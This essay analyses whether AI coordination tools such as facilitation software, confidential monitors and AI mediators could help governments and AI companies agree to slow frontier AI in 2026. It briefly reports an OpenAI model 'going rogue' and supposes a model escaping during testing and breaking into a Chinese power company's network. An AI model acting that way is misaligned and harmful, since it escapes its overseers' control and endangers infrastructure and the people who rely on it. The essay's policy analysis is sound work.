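Forethought gives no test for which tools count as "defence-favoured". A reasonable test is whether a tool helps the potential victims of a harmful agreement more than the people making it. A tool that passes should still pass after somebody copies it and removes its safeguards.

Fast facilitation works well if everyone can see the summaries and proposals. It helps most in groups too big for an ordinary meeting. A few plotters could run a private copy, but they would gain little because they can already talk to each other.

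Charter tech, which looks for weaknesses in rules, is harder to judge. A company's founders could use it to find and close a loophole in their charter, but a hostile investor could find the same loophole. If amending the charter takes 60 days and exploiting the loophole takes one, the investor has the advantage. Wide access, which Forethought favours, would help, but the tool would do most good if people used it before adopting the rules, when nobody can exploit them yet.

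Confidential monitoring in its basic form fails the test because it helps a cartel at least as much as it helps the cartel's victims. To fix this, the auditor could accept only agreements whose terms are public. States could publish a treaty and keep secret only the data the auditor reads, but a cartel would be very unlikely to publish the prices its members had agreed to charge. However, rivals want to read the auditor's code before they trust it, and anyone who can copy the code may be able to remove the requirement for public terms.

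Forethought expects that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm. It still calls the balance an open question and asks for more analysis of which versions, if any, are reliably beneficial.

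## Is the real obstacle unwillingness that no tool removes?

Tools that find or check agreements are no use to someone who would refuse to sign one, so builders could finish every tool on Forethought's list and find that nobody in power wanted to use it. Governments already have skilled negotiators, and the big AI developers can hire as many lawyers as they like. If they still haven't agreed to slow down, the simplest explanation is that they don't want to. They may expect to win, distrust the other side, worry about voters or investors, or think the danger is imaginary.

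The research group AI Impacts raises this objection on its blog. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, yet all keep racing to develop it. AI Impacts doubts that the four, if they met and decided they wanted a joint pause, would fail to persuade the other people they needed or to work out how to police it. China's leader would also have to agree, but AI Impacts asks why people are so sure that he can't be persuaded.

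David Sacks, who has shaped much of President Trump's AI policy, made a similar argument from the opposite camp. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he wrote that developers who find their own models frightening should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His version is weaker because a developer that pauses alone gets a payoff of 1 in the pause-or-race game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise found that the companies agreed none of them could risk slowing down alone.

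This reply does not answer AI Impacts' version, because the four could slow down together. Competition law is part of what stops them, but they also want different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants slower development, says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed Amodei's call but then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases does little about one of Amodei's two main worries, that companies use AI systems internally to build their successors. A facilitation tool could have exposed this disagreement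 quickly, but it could not have made Musk and Amodei want the same agreement.

### Refusals that depend on beliefs

Even a flat refusal depends on beliefs, which can change. As an invented example, suppose state A values winning an AI race at 20, losing it at 0, and a joint pause at 10. If the race ends in disaster, A gets −30 whoever was ahead. Suppose also that A is sure the pause would hold.

| What A believes | Racing is worth | Does A accept the pause? |
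|---|---|---|
| It has an 80% chance of winning, and there is no danger | 16 | No |
| It has an 80% chance of winning, but there is a 20% risk of disaster first | 6.8 | Yes |
| It has a 45% chance of winning, and there is no danger | 9 | Yes |
| It has an 80% chance of winning and there is no danger, but winning is worth only 12 | 9.6 | Yes |

Trump's public position in September 2026 was close to the first row. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins," that the United States was leading, and that robots would not take over the world.

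Fearon doubts that winning would bring so much. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike, or defend perfectly against its missiles. A state with an enormous economic lead still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, leaders who expect AI to decide everything should move towards the last row. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for stability than what it can do, which is close to Drexler's view that governments fail to recognise their options.

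A trusted AI forecaster might therefore change a refusal, but leaders already have forecasts. In a survey described in Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. Two months later, Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax". He would have little reason to trust a forecaster built on those companies' models. Honest forecasts can also make refusal more likely. If A learns that its chance of winning is 90 percent, the value of racing rises from 16 to 18.

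### Better terms and better timing

Some refusals depend on the terms. In May 2026 Trump backed away from an executive order that included voluntary testing of new AI models. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks had reportedly indicated he would not oppose the testing, then told Trump he feared it would turn into a licensing system. The order still came out later. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the American government's growing control over AI, Leicht says Sacks won only a slight delay and a shorter review of each model.

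The shorter review may have made the order easier to accept, as people who want better drafting and negotiation tools would expect. Leicht gives more weight to fear. He says officials who had never specialised in technology became alarmed about security, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had heard from small banks worried about cyberattacks. The terms and the fear probably both mattered, but drafting software would have helped only with the terms.

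Another way to address unwillingness is to make agreement more profitable. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian uses of AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into each side's secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved products and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. A negotiating tool could help design such rewards, though governments would still have to pay for them.

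Even a sincere promise may never take effect without workable terms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Nobody can apply this promise without deciding what counts as close and whose values are acceptable. If OpenAI decides, it can always conclude that no rival qualifies. An arbitration system could make the decision instead, but OpenAI would have to be willing to accept an arbitrator it did not control.

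The remaining reply is that tools must be ready before leaders become willing to use them, because that willingness may be brief. *The scramble*, a forum essay on how Washington might handle an AI emergency, predicts that the president would have to make critical decisions quickly, using existing plans and technology, without a long period for officials to study verification. Trump's shifts give this some support. In July he floated further controls on AI after an OpenAI model had gone rogue, and by mid-September he was ridiculing the idea. Nobody can start and finish a two-year engineering project in a two-month opening. The same episode is discouraging for treaties, though, because nine months of talks would have outlasted the opening even with every tool ready.

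### Which obstacles did people name in 2026?

Statements by governments and companies are imperfect evidence of what stops them from reaching agreements. A developer that doesn't want to slow down has a reason to blame poor verification, because that sounds better than admitting it wants to win. A government that would accept a deal may act uninterested to get better terms. Still, a useful question is what would have changed if the stated obstacle had disappeared.

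*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, is the best evidence that some insiders want tools. More than 1,300 people signed it within days, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Internet Governance Project thinks the letter revives old fears of runaway AI, but accepts that competition discourages any one company from slowing down.

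Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to carry out a slowdown if one ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. Their request therefore fits the argument for building the tools early, though it is little evidence of whether their employers would use them. Many of the tools would not be AI systems.

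In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. He proposed three steps and named an obstacle to each.

Promises to slow down are hard to verify, so Amodei's first step is for each developer to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this at once, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and by November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. AI could help these human evaluators read more code, but Anthropic was willing to let outsiders in, so the step went ahead without an AI auditor that keeps secrets.

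He named competition law as the obstacle to his second step, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and no coordination tool can change that law. For the third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, he again named the difficulty of checking compliance. AI inspectors might matter more here, because neither government is likely to let the other's staff work in its laboratories as if they were employees. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also gives distrust between the parties as the reason verification has to be central.

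Many critics objected to Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks suspected an attempt to hobble newer rivals through regulation. Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. This resembles Fearon's problem of private information, because outsiders cannot see Amodei's motives. Human or AI evaluators can report what Anthropic does but can't show why. An action that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of motive than another essay, and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next flagship model at least required one.

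Trump justified his refusal to slow down by saying that the government already had enough power over AI companies, alleging a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and arguing that China would gain most if the United States slowed, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. Verification could address the argument about China, which would gain much less from a slowdown that bound it too, but not Trump's wish to stay ahead. Vice President JD Vance was milder and acknowledged that AI carries risks.

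Beijing also had doubts about the call to slow down. The foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt global efforts to govern AI. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some reason to think so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and insists that no slowdown should let it overtake the United States. An AI mediator could search for packages that trade access to chips for inspections, but only if both governments were willing to negotiate over chips, and Washington would not be if it followed Amodei's advice.

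The first step may not require an agreement with China. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules and widening them later, partly because slower American progress would slow China too. josefely (2026) disagrees, arguing in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country does not work.

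josefely also cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. If the United States can act alone, the bottleneck lies in Washington, between a public that wants slower progress and a president who does not. Negotiation software would be a strange remedy for that. An election or a large accident seems more likely to shift it, and The Straits Times thought that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

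### Two agreements that did happen

Trump refused to slow down but still accepted some agreements. Within about two weeks of calling the danger a hoax, he had agreed to a dialogue with China and signed the White House accord.

The accord promised outside auditors and supervision by company boards, both of which are ways to check compliance. AI auditors might make those checks cheaper and more thorough. But the accord has no penalties, and adding them required no new technology. The government could have sought a law, or at least written fines into the text. The parties most likely chose to leave penalties out, so a tool for credible commitments would have been something they had not asked for.

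The agreement with China was about communication. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

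In November Bessent said the channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He named misunderstanding as the obstacle. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, and that they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi for the third time that year (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi agreed on human control of military AI later that month.

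Of all the developments in 2026, this dialogue was the best fit for coordination tools. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, a useful warning would have to explain what the model can do, which is information Washington would rather keep secret. A confidential system could hold the details, compare them with the company's defences and give the Chinese engineers only a list of systems to disconnect. It might also help the two sides agree in advance on which incidents count as serious. But Trump and Xi set up the channel without any such system, and neither country gave up any part of its position in the race to do so. A tool could have made this agreement work better, but nothing the leaders said suggests that it would have led them to a slowdown.

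### Who would let an AI system into the talks?

Governments that want an agreement may still refuse to use AI to reach it. The United Nations in Libya, the African climate negotiators in Bonn and CSIS have used AI to gather views or prepare positions and drafts. None of these uses required a government to trust its secrets to an AI system that its rival also used.

Permission is fairly simple when a ministry can approve its own drafting assistant or a conference host can choose a consultation platform. But an AI mediator requires consent from both governments, and from everyone inside each government who controls the information it needs.

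Treaty law is the easier part. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an act by someone with no authority to represent a state has no legal effect unless the state confirms it later. A foreign minister could confirm terms that an AI delegate had proposed, so the delegate would need no legal powers of its own.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Leicht expects control over American AI policy to drift towards the intelligence agencies. An executive order gives the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying, the job of deciding which models fall under national security rules. He also expects the government to see new models before anyone else. American diplomats might then need the agency's approval to use the best models and to tell a mediator anything important. Intelligence officials would have good reason to refuse, because a treaty with intrusive inspections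 could expose their work. Leicht adds that classifying information makes it much harder for outsiders to check what officials are doing.

Besides leaks and hidden bias, a state that considers using a rival's model has to worry that the rival can take the model away. Leicht says that the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 so sweeping that they removed the model from the market. A foreign ministry that relied on an American model to negotiate could lose access to it halfway through the talks. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would solve that problem, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Leicht expects American officials to portray them as dangerous and as products of theft.

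If the two governments built a mediator together, they would have to decide what it should aim for. Forethought wants its mediator to look for outcomes that are fair as well as acceptable to both sides, but rivals rarely agree on what is fair. The state that is ahead might say a fair limit preserves its lead, while the other might say a fair limit lets both reach the same level. If the builders don't define fairness, the training data will determine how the mediator judges it, and neither parliament will know what standard it applies.

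Karpf's question about who should set the pace applies to such a mediator too. Legislators may reasonably ask which packages it rejected before ministers saw any. To answer, the ministers might have to reveal the confidential information that made the mediator useful. They could publish its instructions and keep the negotiating record secret for some years, as governments often do with diplomatic papers. Opponents of the treaty could still object that a machine wrote it, and the ministers would have to defend it with more than the score the mediator gave it.

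### Why business will probably go first

Diplomats will probably adopt these tools later than businesses, as Forethought expects. Before people let an AI arbitrator or mediator decide anything important, they will want better security and strong evidence that it is impartial.

Businesses can gather evidence of an AI system's reliability much faster than states can. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 percent of cases, an evaluator needs about 300 cases in a row without one. An online marketplace with 10,000 disputes a year handles that many in about 11 days. A foreign ministry that negotiates five comparable treaties a year would need 60 years, and the model would be long obsolete by then.

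As a remedy, Forethought suggests starting early and trying automated negotiation on small questions, like the temperature of an office, before moving to larger ones. An arbitration firm could have an AI system rule on the same evidence as its human arbitrators, while the humans alone decide the case. Comparing the two sets of rulings would show where the system goes wrong before anyone depends on it. Forethought also wants builders to work openly, so that outsiders have time to find faults and learn what to trust.

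This should produce good commercial tools, but their commercial record is weaker evidence of how they would perform in treaty talks than it seems. Few people would spend millions of dollars to corrupt the arbitrator in a dispute over a late delivery. A foreign intelligence service might spend far more to corrupt a mediator in talks on advanced AI, and handling 300 delivery disputes honestly is almost no evidence that the mediator would withstand that.

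Governments could make a more relevant start by running AI alongside their own diplomats. During a real negotiation, a ministry could have a system propose packages and predict the other side's replies, then compare its work with what happened. The ministry would not need the other government's permission. The two sides of the US–China dialogue could also rehearse with invented incidents, which contain no secrets, and let teams from both countries attack the shared system. A few dozen rehearsals would give both governments some experience with an AI mediator before an emergency, when there would be no time to test one, but would not prove that it was safe to use for a treaty.
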